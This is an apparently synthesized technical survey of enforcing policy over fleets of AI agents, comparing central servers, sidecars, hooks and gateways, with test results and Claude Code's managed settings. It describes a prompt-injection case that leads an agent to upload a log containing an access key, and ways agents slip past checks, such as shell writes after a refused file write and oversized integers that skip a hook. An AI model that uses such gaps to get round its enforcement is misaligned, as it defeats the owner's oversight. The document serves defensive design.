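# Central and local enforcement of policy over fleets of AI agents

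## The parts of an enforcement system and the ways to arrange them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, software or a machine. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a developer's files, runs commands and fetches web pages. A fleet is a group of agents that share an owner, operator or vendor, and one company may run thousands of agents. The owner usually wants to limit what they do, for example by banning payments above a certain sum or the sending of customer data to outside addresses. A fleet's policy is the set of rules for which actions its agents may take and under what conditions. Enforcement is the set of mechanisms that keep agents from breaking the policy when they otherwise would.

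Enforcement systems use separate software to check each of an agent's actions before it happens, because putting rules in the agent's instructions does not ensure that it follows them. The model also reads text from strangers, such as web pages, and may follow an instruction hidden there, an attack called prompt injection. The checking software can run on a central server, on the device where the agent runs, or partly on both.

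### One action on a laptop

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent on a company laptop to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent reads a web help page where someone has planted an instruction to upload the crash log to a public file-sharing site. The log contains an access key. The model produces a tool call that would send the log but has not yet run. The call names a tool (one that sends web requests), the arguments (the log) and a target (the site's address).

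An enforcement point now intercepts the call. It holds the action back until it has an answer, then lets it through or blocks it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) lists four common places for an enforcement point: a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The laptop in this example has a hook, which sends a description of the upload to the decision point, the component that determines whether the policy allows an action. In Oathpost, the enforcement system that Shaw built and tested, the description includes the caller's organisation, role and identity; the tool and its arguments; the target; and some counts of recent calls.

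The decision point evaluates every rule for that role and reports a verdict on each. One rule permits uploads only to listed addresses, and the file-sharing site is not on the list, so the decision point denies the upload. For a listed address, it might have permitted the upload on the condition that the access key be removed from the log first. Some designs have a third answer, which is to refer the action to a human. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this happens when an action is lawful but consequential, and the system stores the human's decision with the agent's proposal.

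Oathpost saves a record of its decision before it replies, and gives no decision if it cannot save one, as Shaw explains in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). The hook then receives the denial and drops the upload. The record lists decisions, so it may include an approved upload that never happened, for instance because the laptop lost its connection. In Shaw's tests, which deliberately broke parts of the system, 3.6% of decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting for them.

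Sometimes an enforcement point gets no answer because the server is down or the network is slow. If it fails closed, it refuses the action, so an outage stops work. If it fails open, it lets the action proceed, usually with an alert, so an outage, or an attacker who can cause one, suspends the policy. Oathpost fails open unless an administrator chooses otherwise, even for roles whose denials normally take effect.

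### Four jobs that "central" and "local" blur

The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" come from network engineering. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) used them to describe how networks control who can reserve bandwidth on a router. The enforcement point, which did the blocking, always ran on the router, but the decision point could run either there or on a remote server. In a mixed version, the router made a partial decision and the server made the final one, although the router could reject a request immediately as long as it notified the server.

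For agents, it helps to separate two more jobs, for a total of four: writing the policy, deciding whether to allow each action, blocking those that aren't allowed, and keeping the record. Each job can be done in a different place. On the laptop above, the company's security staff wrote the rules, a server made the decisions, the hook did the blocking, and the record went into the server's database. People could fairly call this system local because the hook runs on the laptop, or central because the server makes the decisions.

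Different teams can write policies even when every other part of the system is centralized. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the team that owns each tool also owns that tool's policy file and changes it through reviewed edits in a version-controlled repository, without coordinating with the central platform team. "Decentralized" in the title refers to who writes the policies and doesn't specify where decisions are made.

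Blocking has also shifted from guarding resources to guarding actions. Guidance on network security from NIST, the US standards body, puts the enforcement point between a user and a resource such as a database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it on the action instead, so an agent that is allowed to read the customer list still needs a further check before it can e-mail everyone on it. How close the block must be to the agent depends on the action. A server can withhold a payment that has to pass through it, but it can stop a command that deletes a file on a laptop only if something on the laptop holds the command back first.

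### Four arrangements

**A server decides every action.** The enforcement point sends each proposed action to a policy server and waits for a decision. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces one such product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against stored policies. In an AWS example, an agent proposes a refund of 450 dollars. The gateway turns the call into a request that names the user, action, resource and arguments, and the policy engine checks, among other things, that the amount is below 500 dollars. Because the check runs outside the agent's code, AWS can promise the same enforcement however a customer builds the agent, though only for actions that go through the gateway. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives what is probably the best reason for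 deciding centrally, which is that some rules depend on what an agent did several steps ago or on what other agents are doing, and an engine that serves the whole fleet can keep track of both.

**A central controller sets the policy, and each device applies it locally.** The controller stores the policy and sends it to the fleet in advance, but takes no part in individual decisions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent with a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts the agent's requests and messages and allows, edits or denies them under rules from the controller. The paper takes the idea of central control from SANE and Ethane, two earlier designs for computer networks. A company that governs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through its managed settings divides the work in much the same way.

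**Rules and decisions are both local**, with no outside controller involved. *HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart homes, keeps a policy file in the home's own system. Before any device changes state, one component checks the request against that file and issues a short-lived permit that names the device, the permitted operation and an expiry time. The software that drives each device rejects a command if its permit is missing, expired or too narrow to cover it.

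**Authority is split.** A central command takes effect only with several signatures, or with consent at the receiving end. In Microsoft's device-management service Intune, a company can require a second administrator to approve a change to a policy or script, or an order to wipe a device, before Intune carries it out, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. Administrators cannot approve their own requests, and a request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* that requiring a second approval can delay configuration changes.

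Split authority can be combined with any of the other arrangements and applied to different jobs. Intune splits authority over both changing rules and issuing commands. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AI chips, in which a small group of states would each have to sign every firmware update, so any of them could veto a new rule. The veto protects against abuse, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk hold up a rule that the others want.

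Other designs split the decision itself. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) guards medical records with several independent nodes that each evaluate the policy and sign an answer. Access requires a strict majority, so an intruder would have to control three of five nodes. The system refuses access when too few nodes respond. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) binds a robot to a mission that its operator has signed and requires more than one approval for riskier actions. A notice on the wall that tells the robot to deliver elsewhere therefore has no effect, even if the model treats it as genuine. An organisation can also give its devices fixed local limits that the controller cannot remove with an ordinary command.

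| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Where the decision happens | Who can change the rules for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server decides | Central staff | Policy server | Central staff, at once |
| Central rules, local decisions | Central staff | Device | Central staff, as devices receive the update |
| Local rules, local decisions | Owner of the device or site | Device or site | Nobody in a single step |
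| Split authority | Depends on the arrangement beneath it | Server, device or several nodes | Several parties together |

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging whether the parts of an enforcement system can be relied on, wherever they sit, comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people might be hostile and able to write programs. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate a whole system. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to use data, equipment or another program against what the program's user is allowed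 to do. The mechanism must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test fully.

A coding agent is much like Anderson's malicious user. It is already inside the system, it writes programs, and an outsider may have subverted it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the three requirements to current coding agents and concludes that rules written in the prompt meet none of them. The operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a downloaded file all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart.

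The requirement that the monitor always run is part of a broader principle from 1975, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, an enforcement point that saves time by remembering an earlier "yes" must discard that answer when the policy changes. Real systems miss some cases. Li and colleagues found that when a coding agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command shell, because only the file tool had the check. *ClawLess* (2026) works at a lower level and intercepts the system calls through which any program on the machine opens files or uses the network. Even there, Linux has two nearly identical calls for opening a file, so an agent could bypass a monitor that covered only one. In Oathpost, Shaw found that a tool call containing an integer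 of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more never reached the decision point through the hook. A fail-closed session refused the call without recording a decision, and a fail-open session did not stop it. The agent chooses the integer, so it could avoid the check even though the policy was correct.

Enforcement is harder to protect from tampering on a laptop than on a server. Coding agents commonly run with all the permissions of the developer who started them, so if the developer can edit the hook's settings, the agent can too, unless something else prevents it. Moving the decision to a server puts the rules out of the agent's reach, but the hook stays on the laptop, where the agent may still be able to edit its settings.

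The demand for a small, checkable mechanism gets the least attention. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 permission systems for agents. Eleven had some formal definition of their policies, but none had verified the code that enforces them, although that code is a fairly small part of any agent. Some newer designs also make the mechanism harder to check. The sidecars of Tran and colleagues apply fixed rules to clear-cut cases but send requests that depend on context or purpose to a semantic engine. The controller supplies a list of approved models for that engine. It may catch misuse that no fixed rule describes, but it is hard to see how anyone could test a language model as thoroughly as Anderson wanted.

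### A fleet of 10,000 agents

Suppose a company has 10,000 coding agents, each on an employee's laptop, and, for convenience, that each proposes one action every ten seconds during an eight-hour day. Together they propose 1,000 actions a second, or 28.8 million a day. An enforcement point that missed one action in a million would miss about 29 a day. If a new rule has reached 99% of the laptops, 100 agents still work under the old one. A broken hook on one laptop leaves that laptop's agent unchecked, while a mistaken rule from the controller can affect all 10,000.

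A company choosing an arrangement for this fleet has to answer several questions:

- How much can the decision point see of the action and of the rest of the fleet, and how long does an answer take?
- How soon do a new rule and a stop command reach every agent, and what does an agent do when it has lost contact?
- What can an intruder do after taking over the controller?
- What can a person with the laptop in hand do to the enforcement on it, or the agent itself?
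- How far does one bad rule or faulty update spread before anyone can halt it?
- Can an outsider check that the record is complete and unaltered?
- Who may command the agents, who may refuse, and what changes if a law or a vendor's contract requires that someone can control them from a distance?

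## Where an action is decided and what each place can see

A decision point gets its information about an action from what the enforcement point sends it and what it has stored from earlier actions. Both depend on where the decision point runs. It can run inside the agent's process, as code wrapped around each tool; beside the agent, as a separate program on the same machine; or on a server that many agents consult. Moving it away from the agent usually lets it compare more agents but gives it less detail about each one.

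| Where the decision happens | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Full arguments and the tool's definition; sometimes the agent's plan | Other agents' actions; anything done outside the wrapped tools |
| Beside the agent | Requests leaving the agent; files on the same machine; that agent's history | Agents on other machines, unless something shares their history |
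| On a server | History from every agent that reports to it | Local detail that the enforcement point did not send; actions that never reach it |

### Three harmless steps that leak payroll data

The difference matters most when each action looks harmless alone. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents at one company. An accounting agent reads payroll records, a finance agent uses the results in a budget report, and a sales agent later sends the report to a customer. Nobody has attacked the agents, and each does its ordinary work, but together they have sent payroll data outside the company.

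Suppose each agent had its own decision point, which recorded only that agent's actions. The accounting agent's decision point would have a record that the data came from payroll, but no record of the e-mail. The sales agent's decision point would check the e-mail, but its records would show only that the report came from finance. To refuse the e-mail, a decision point has to be able to trace the report back to payroll.

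OpenAgentFlow does this with a shared enforcement point. It converts every proposed action, such as a click on a screen or a call to a tool, into a common record that includes the session, agent, target and content. In the payroll case, the software around the payroll system would report each salary it returned, and the enforcement point would store the value with its source. When the sales agent proposed the e-mail, the enforcement point would search the text for stored values, find the salaries, and apply a rule against sending payroll data to outside addresses. It would ignore the agents' claims about where the data came from, since an agent can be wrong or manipulated. If the report gave only a department's total, the text would contain none of the stored values, and a later stage, in which a language model judges the action, would have to catch the leak.

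Chen and colleagues tested the system on 300 cases of their own, of which it should have blocked 172 and allowed 128. It decided 282 correctly (94%), missing eight attacks and blocking ten harmless actions. Most errors came from disguised values and from harmless values, such as order numbers, that resembled protected data.

In the same test, an existing rule-based monitor called AgentSpec blocked none of the 172 attacks when it received only the current action. When it also received the earlier actions in the session, with the same kind of rules, it decided 279 of the 300 cases correctly, almost as many as OpenAgentFlow. Tracking the source of each value, as OpenAgentFlow does, helped more in a second set of 200 cases, where OpenAgentFlow wrongly blocked three of 47 harmless actions and AgentSpec with history blocked 11. Adding history can also reduce accuracy. Llama Guard, a language model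 that classifies text as safe or unsafe, decided 262 cases correctly on the first set, but only 220 when the earlier actions were placed before the current one as plain text.

These cases mostly involve leaks that the system's rules cover, so ordinary use would probably be harder for it. In 98 runs with agents operating real apps on an Android emulator, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks.

Another test used a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, each with a user's request, the agent's history and a proposed tool call. OpenAgentFlow decided 97.6% of them correctly. It stopped 340 of 352 unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 17 of 868 safe ones. Language models did most of the judging in this test. The system sent the 502 cases that most needed review to a larger model, and a smaller model decided the rest. When the larger model judged every case alone, it was right 91.5% of the time and stopped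 11.4% of the safe actions. These results are good evidence for screening cases before asking a large model, but weaker evidence about leaks between agents, because the system treated each case as a separate session.

A shared enforcement point also makes rules easier to change. In 30 further cases, the researchers installed new rules after deployment without altering any agent, and 27 cases came out as intended. The three failures came from matching errors; for example, the system could mistake a short number for part of a stored phone number. The new rules did take effect, but the test did not measure how long a rule would take to reach a large fleet.

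OpenAgentFlow cannot check an action that reaches its target by a route without an enforcement point. Such a gap can also make later checks miss violations. If the accounting agent read the payroll database by an unmonitored route, the system would not store the salaries, and the sales agent's e-mail might then pass.

None of this requires a remote server. If the three agents share a machine, a program on that machine can store the history. If they run on three laptops, a component that all three can reach has to store it.

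### The case for one decision point

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the controls companies already own. Most companies have separate controls for networks, identities, devices and data. When an agent schedules a meeting and notifies the people invited, each of the four may make its own decision from part of the facts, so all four can approve an action that nobody authorised. The firewall has information about the destination, and the identity system has information about which agent is calling, but neither has information about the agent's plan or how the agent got its authority.

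Tallam would have one component, the "reasoning plane", make the decision and the four existing controls carry it out. It would consider the agent's plan, the session so far, earlier decisions, and the chain of people and agents through which authority passed. An agent's effective permissions are those that everyone in the chain holds:

K* = K<sub>1</sub> ∩ K<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ K<sub>n</sub>

Here K<sub>1</sub> is the set of permissions of the person who started the task, and K<sub>n</sub> is the set passed to the last agent. Suppose a user who may read documents and write e-mail starts an assistant, and the assistant hands a document to a second agent with permission only to read it. Even if an attacker takes over the second agent, it cannot write e-mail through the system because its set lacks that permission.

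The decision point can also reduce an agent's permissions during a session. After an agent reads a confidential document, the decision point can remove the agent's permission to send anything outside the company until the session ends. This would stop a single agent from reading payroll data and then e-mailing it to a customer. In the three-agent version, this restriction works only if the decision point treats all three agents' work as one session.

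Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for the vendor SuperAgentX AI, make a case based more on upkeep in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. They argue that companies build the same rules separately into identity systems, AI filters, workflow software and compliance tools, which duplicates work and leads to inconsistent enforcement. Their "policy kernel" converts each request to a common form that specifies who is acting, the action, the resource it affects and the context. It then returns a decision and any obligations, such as getting a human's approval or writing an audit record. This is a good argument for one set of rules and one way to evaluate them, but a company could have both by running identical engines in many places.

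Tallam's design puts the reasoning plane beside the agent or inside its process to limit delay. The design can intervene at seven moments in an action, from forming the plan to sealing the record, and the delays from crossing the network each time would add up. "One decision point" here means that each action gets one decision based on all the facts, not that a whole fleet consults one server.

That placement brings back the problem of shared history. If every laptop has its own copy of the reasoning plane, the copies must exchange information to catch the payroll leak, which also adds network traffic. Tallam tested the decision engine alone, with simulated agents and controls, so the results don't measure that traffic.

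The design also needs agent software that can pause at the right moments. Tallam writes that nearly all agent software can pause just before a tool call, but few systems expose the agent's plan. Without the plan, a decision point that has a record of the payroll read can still block the e-mail, but it can't reject the whole task before the agent has read anything.

### Central rules with decisions near the agent

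Tran and colleagues base their sidecar design, in which the central controller only supplies the rules, on SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007). By their account, SANE replaced a company's mixture of firewalls and access lists with a single layer of protection. A central server made all access decisions, and the network's switches only enforced them. Ethane extended the approach to policies for a whole network, with a central controller managing simple switches. Its main argument was that a policy works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. Chen and colleagues also cite Ethane as a model for keeping policy outside individual agents.

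These precedents support writing rules centrally and making the checks unavoidable. They give less support to deciding locally, because SANE's server made the decisions itself. A sidecar also has a harder task than a SANE switch. A connection rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved company but, as Tran and colleagues point out, not from telling an approved company too much. To prevent that, the sidecar has to assess the content and purpose of a message.

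Tran and colleagues also defend their design against Saltzer, Reed and Clark's 1984 end-to-end argument about which functions belong in a communication network and which belong in the programs at its ends. They take the argument to mean that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. This is narrower than the common summary, "keep the network dumb", which would count against putting policy checks in the network. The agent is the endpoint for its own outgoing messages, but an agent that has fallen for a hidden instruction cannot reliably block the leak that the instruction calls for, so the check should go elsewhere.

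This is a convincing reason not to rely on the model to police itself, but it doesn't settle where else the check should go, since a wrapper, a sidecar and a server all sit outside the model. The researchers go further and claim that central control outside the agent "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere", but the limitations they list contradict this. An attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the sidecar approves a leak, and the sidecar loses track of data once an outside service has it.

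Some checks can be completed only where the tool does its work. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to widen the channels in a battery cooling plate from 1.5 mm to 1.6 mm. The design program may save the file and report success even though the width has not changed. A decision point that had only the request and the reply could not detect this, so something has to open the saved file and measure the channel.

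Wang and colleagues also favour central rules with enforcement near the agent or tool, and cite the same advice from the makers of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a policy engine. In their design, a central service decides which tools an agent may use for a task, and software beside the tool checks the actual files and settings. The system that holds the company's official design makes the final check before accepting a change.

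That last check has to be made centrally. Suppose an agent starts a long simulation of the cooling plate, and a colleague changes the official design before the simulation finishes. The agent's permission was valid at the start, but the result now applies to an old version. The system that holds the official design would have a record of the change, which a decision point on the agent's machine might lack.

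The split also affects what can continue during an outage. In Wang and colleagues' system, high-risk changes stop, while low-risk reading may continue with logging, although nobody may use the results as formal evidence. An offline device may work from an expiring copy of the rules, but any action that depends on the current official design must wait. Wang and colleagues tested selected parts of their system and did not compare different placements, so their case for local enforcement rests on reasoning.

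### One policy at four places

Central rules are useful only if a rule has the same effect wherever a device applies it. Shaw tested whether this holds across Oathpost's four enforcement points (the wrapper, hook, network proxy and tool gateway), which all called the same decision service on the same laptop. Shaw built the system and wrote the tests, and no one has repeated the work on a different system.

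The test used 1,540 made-up requests. Shaw sent each one directly to the decision service in the wrapper's format, as a baseline, and then through each of the other enforcement points that could carry it. In all 1,865 resulting comparisons, the decision, the result of every rule and any edits to the request were the same.

The exceptions were five other requests containing very large integers, which the hook mishandles. Before contacting the decision service, the hook measured each request's size with a component that could not write such integers. It handled the resulting error as if the request were too big and the decision service would refuse it too. The service could handle these numbers, and denied the same requests when they came by the other routes. The fault was in a small local check that ran before the policy did, and such checks are a sensible place to look for faults in other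 systems.

Many requests could not pass through every enforcement point at all:

| Enforcement point | What it can send to the decision service | Requests it could not carry, of 1,540 | Of these, due to the test set-up | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | Baseline | – | 39.5 ms |
| Hook | The tool's name and input; a file path or web address for some built-in tools | 1,188 (77%) | 857 | 43.9 ms |
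| Network proxy | The destination and the main fields of the request | 367 (24%) | 0 | 54.7 ms |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name and arguments; the caller's identity comes from the gateway's settings | 1,195 (78%) | 878 | 91.8 ms |

The high figures for the hook and the gateway are mostly due to the adapters, the test programs that fed requests to each enforcement point. For example, the gateway supports network destinations, but its adapter had no settings for them. Excluding requests that failed only for such reasons, each of the three enforcement points was unable to carry between 21% and 24% of requests. Shaw identified the adapter failures by reading the code and did not test the missing routes.

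The remaining limits affect which rules a company can enforce. A web request has no field for a chain of delegation, so Oathpost's proxy could not supply the chain that Tallam's permission rule needs. None of the three enforcement points could send the expiry time of a caller's credentials.

A missing fact can also keep a rule from applying. When a request arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks any rule about destinations as "not applicable" and lets the request through if nothing else forbids it. A company could write a correct list of approved destinations, install only a gateway that has no destination settings, and still have no control over where its agents send data. Someone would have to read the record to see that the rule did not apply.

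Shaw also deliberately introduced faults into the enforcement points to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of request and fault in which the fault could make a difference. The faults came from the test suite's own list, so this mainly shows that the tests caught what Shaw had designed them to catch. The tests missed 73 of a broader set of 149 small changes to the code, though some of those 73 had no effect on behaviour.

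Comparing decisions alone would have missed many of the deliberate faults. When an enforcement point dropped a request's arguments, the decision service's response changed in only 120 of 217 cases. The tests caught the other 97 by also comparing the request the service received with the one the caller made. A fault like this does no harm until someone writes a rule about the missing argument, at which point the rule fails and the decision doesn't show why.

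As a further safeguard, Oathpost's decision service evaluates each request with two separately written engines and refuses to decide if they disagree about which rules the request breaks. Shaw made small changes to the engines' code and got results from 343 altered versions. In 228 of them (66%), the engines disagreed on at least one request, so the service would have refused to decide. No test detected the changes in another 86 (25%), though some of those changes were harmless.

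The comparison between engines also missed two kinds of change. Five changes were in code that both engines used, so both gave the same wrong answer, and only expected answers written by a person exposed the errors. The live comparison also ignores the edits that the service orders, such as removing an access key from a request, so it missed seven changes that affected only those edits.

### How long a decision takes

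Shaw's median delays of 39.5 to 91.8 ms cover the whole check, including both engines and writing a record to a database before the reply. Every request went to the same service on the same laptop, so the differences come from the enforcement points and don't show whether a remote server is slower than a local engine, or by how much.

Rule evaluation by itself can be much faster. Tallam's engine averaged roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision with 32 rules. In OpenAgentFlow, the two stages that use fixed rules and stored values finished 99% of their decisions in under half a millisecond. Neither figure includes the time needed to contact another machine.

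Using a language model makes a far bigger difference to speed. Chen and colleagues adapted VeriSafe, a system for checking actions on phones, into two versions. One applied only fixed rules and took 0.09 ms on average. The other first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe the action, and took 1,206 ms. The slower version was right in 57.2% of 500 cases, compared with 52.4% for the faster one. A local sidecar that consults a large model for every action could easily be slower than a remote server that applies fixed rules.

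None of these tests measures network delay separately, but a rough calculation can estimate its effect. In the fleet of 10,000 coding agents described earlier, each agent proposes an action every ten seconds. If a round trip to the server takes 50 ms, one check per action would use 0.5% of each agent's time, and checking at all seven of Tallam's moments would use 3.5%. For an agent that controls a machine and acts ten times a second, a single check per action would use half the available time, so a local decision would make much more sense.

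The server would also have to handle 1,000 requests a second. If each took 40 ms to process, about 40 would be in progress at any moment, which is a modest load for a service that can run on several machines. So for coding agents, delay is a fairly weak reason to avoid a central server, and a stronger reason is that agents may lose contact with it.

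## How rules and stop commands reach agents, and what happens when the link fails

An agent that loses contact with its controller can still work under the company's rules, but only if they reached its device beforehand. Delivery takes six steps: someone publishes a policy at the controller, each device fetches it or receives a push, and the device then verifies it, saves a copy (a cache), applies the rules to its agents and confirms that it has done so. A new rule can stall at any step. Until it takes effect, the device applies rules that the controller has already replaced, and the length of that period is the device's staleness.

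A controller that pushes changes keeps a connection open to every device and sends each change immediately. A device that polls checks for changes at intervals, so it gets them later, but the controller doesn't have to track which devices are connected. A laptop that is asleep misses a push, so a fleet that relies on pushes also needs some polling.

### Following one rule through Claude Code

A company can deliver its policy to Claude Code in two ways. With server-managed settings, each copy of Claude Code downloads the policy from Anthropic's servers. With endpoint-managed settings, the company's own device-management software writes the policy onto each machine, as a file, a macOS profile or a Windows registry entry. Either way, the managed values override the developer's own settings, with a few exceptions. Anthropic changes the details often, and several of those below depend on the installed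 version.

Suppose a security team wants to use server-delivered settings to stop its agents from reading files that hold passwords. An Owner of the company's Claude account enters the rule in an admin console. The console checks the text against a published format and warns of errors, but it still lets the Owner save a faulty policy, because the published format can lag behind the newest release. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about who gets the rule. The guide to server-managed settings describes one policy for the whole organisation, while the general guide to managed settings describes separate policies for different groups on the Enterprise plan.

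Each laptop downloads the policy when Claude Code starts, then checks for changes every hour while a session is open. Claude Code skips the download if a developer's shell settings send it to another model provider or address. A job that signs in with an API key gets the settings of whichever organisation owns the key. Keys from Anthropic's developer console belong to a separate organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so an automated build that used one would run without the password rule.

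Claude Code then checks the download. It drops entries it cannot read and applies the rest, which could leave a policy with permissions but no prohibitions. To prevent that, if it cannot read the list of forbidden actions at all, it does not apply the list of permitted ones either. These checks don't catch rules that are well formed but wrong.

The laptop keeps a copy of the policy. At the next start, Claude Code applies this copy immediately and downloads a fresh one in the background. If the download fails, the saved copy stays in force. A few saved values, such as the address of a network proxy, have no effect until the server confirms them, because a bad proxy address could redirect the download meant to replace it.

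Most changes reach running sessions without a restart, though a new default model takes effect only at the next launch. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before it applies hooks, settings that run shell commands, or settings that weaken the sandbox (the barrier around what the agent's commands can reach). If the developer declines, Claude Code exits. The laptop in the first section enforced its policy through a hook, so a new version of that hook could go unapplied while its owner was away. Runs that cannot show a dialog, such as scripts, apply the settings for that run without asking, so the approval step does not protect machines that run agents unattended.

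Someone at the laptop can run two commands to confirm that the rule arrived. One shows the source of the policy in force, and the other shows whether the download succeeded and which entries Claude Code dropped. An audit log records who changed the policy and the old and new values. Neither the commands nor the log counts how many of 10,000 laptops have the new rule, so a company that wants that number has to collect it with other software.

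### The first launch and the option to refuse

A laptop that has never downloaded the policy has no saved copy to use. When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the download. If the download takes longer, or the session starts without a sign-in, the session opens while the download continues, and the agent briefly works without the server's rules. If the download fails, the session continues without those rules and shows a warning.

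A company can close this gap with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting, which makes Claude Code exit at startup unless it has just downloaded the policy. The setting normally arrives with the policy, so it protects every launch except the first. To cover the first launch, the company has to put the setting on the device through its own management software. For some accounts, Anthropic can also require that a session have either the settings or a recent copy of them before it can start.

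Both measures apply only at startup. The hourly check fails open, so a session that began with fresh rules keeps using them if later checks fail. A company can set a minimum version of Claude Code, which blocks an outdated program from starting but does not end one that is already running.

A partial failure, in which the settings download fails but the model still responds, is riskier than losing the network altogether. A session that downloads its settings from Anthropic normally gets its model from there too, so without a connection, a command already under way may finish, but the model cannot issue another.

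### Server or device

| | Server-managed | Endpoint-managed |
|---|---|---|
| When a new rule reaches the device | At the next start or hourly check | When the company's software writes it there |
| First launch | Can begin before the rules arrive | Rules can already be in place |
| If the policy is missing | Uses the saved copy, or none on a new machine | Runs without it |
| If the policy is badly formed | Drops the bad entries and applies the rest | Refuses to start if it cannot parse the file at all |
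| Who can alter it on the device | The user can edit the saved copy, until the next download | Usually only an administrator |
| Sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud | Mostly covered | Not covered |

Many companies would want both, and Anthropic recommends the combination when some developers reach the model through other providers. But combining them can accidentally remove a protection, because by default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of the settings in the others. The server ranks first, followed by device-management profiles, files, and then a part of the Windows registry that ordinary users can edit.

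Suppose a company keeps its password rule in a file on every laptop, and someone later uses the server only to set a default model. Claude Code then applies the server's policy and skips the file, so the password rule stops applying. It gives no warning, although its status command lists the skipped file. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to merge the sources instead. Merging combines their lists of rules, and where two sources set the same lock, the stricter value applies.

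Anthropic describes server-managed settings as a client-side control, "not a security boundary". The software that enforces them runs on the developer's machine, and if the company doesn't manage that machine, the developer can bypass them without administrator rights. Anthropic recommends endpoint-managed settings for stronger enforcement, because the operating system can protect the settings file. Neither kind of setting governs other programs, so the policy doesn't cover a developer who calls the same model from a different tool.

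### How long the old rules last

The figures below give a rough comparison of these delays. They are illustrative, not measured, and assume 10,000 agents running day and night, instead of eight hours a day as in the earlier example.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent polls once an hour | 10,000 × 0.5 hours | 5,000 agent-hours under old rules, per change |
| Updates reach agents evenly over 30 days | 10,000 × 360 hours | 3.6 million agent-hours under old rules, per change |
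| 200 agents are offline for 72 hours after a change | 200 × 72 hours | 14,400 agent-hours under old rules |
| A policy server works 99.9% of the time and agents fail closed | 10,000 × 8.76 hours | 87,600 agent-hours of stopped work, per year |

If each agent proposes an action every ten seconds, 5,000 agent-hours contain 1.8 million actions. If one action in a million breaks the new rule, about two violations would go unblocked with hourly polling, compared with about 1,300 when updates take a month. Hourly polling is probably good enough for most rules, but it is too slow for a rule that someone writes during an attack.

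Polling more often doesn't reduce the staleness from offline agents. Checking every five minutes instead of every hour cuts the 5,000 agent-hours of staleness to about 417 and generates 33 requests a second across the fleet. But the 200 offline agents, 2% of the fleet, still add 14,400 agent-hours, nearly three times as much as hourly polling adds for the whole fleet. This matters only if they can act while offline, as an agent with a model on its own device can.

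The last row of the table measures lost work, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. If the agents failed open instead, they would run without a policy for 87,600 agent-hours during the same outages, taking about 31.5 million actions. Agents that decide locally from a saved copy of the rules avoid both outcomes, because they keep working under rules that are mostly current. This is the best argument for central rules with local decisions.

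A company can also put an expiry time on the saved copy of the rules, as Wang and colleagues suggest. If the 200 offline agents had to stop once their rules were four hours old, they would work for 800 agent-hours under the old rules and be idle for 13,600. The expiry time can be shorter for riskier actions.

### What a disconnected decision point cannot know

A saved copy works well for a rule like the one about password files, because the device has everything it needs to apply the rule. Rules that depend on facts held elsewhere are harder. In *CAP for Networks*, Panda, Scott and colleagues (2013) proved that for some of these rules no design can succeed. They started from the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several machines. When a failure splits such a database into parts that cannot communicate (a partition), the database cannot both keep its data consistent and keep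 answering every request.

Panda and colleagues considered a computer network with several controllers, each managing its own group of switches and computers. Policies name a computer by a permanent identity, but switches forward traffic by address, and a computer's address changes when it moves. The controllers communicate over a separate network, so they can lose contact with each other while ordinary traffic still flows.

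Suppose a policy forbids computer A to reach computer D, and different controllers manage the two. If the link between the controllers fails and D then moves to a new address, A's controller receives no update. It would also receive none if D had moved to a different address or stayed put, so no algorithm can determine which address to block. A's controller can block all traffic to the other controller's computers, which obeys the policy but cuts off computers that A is allowed to reach. Or it can let everything through, which keeps the network available but may connect A to D.

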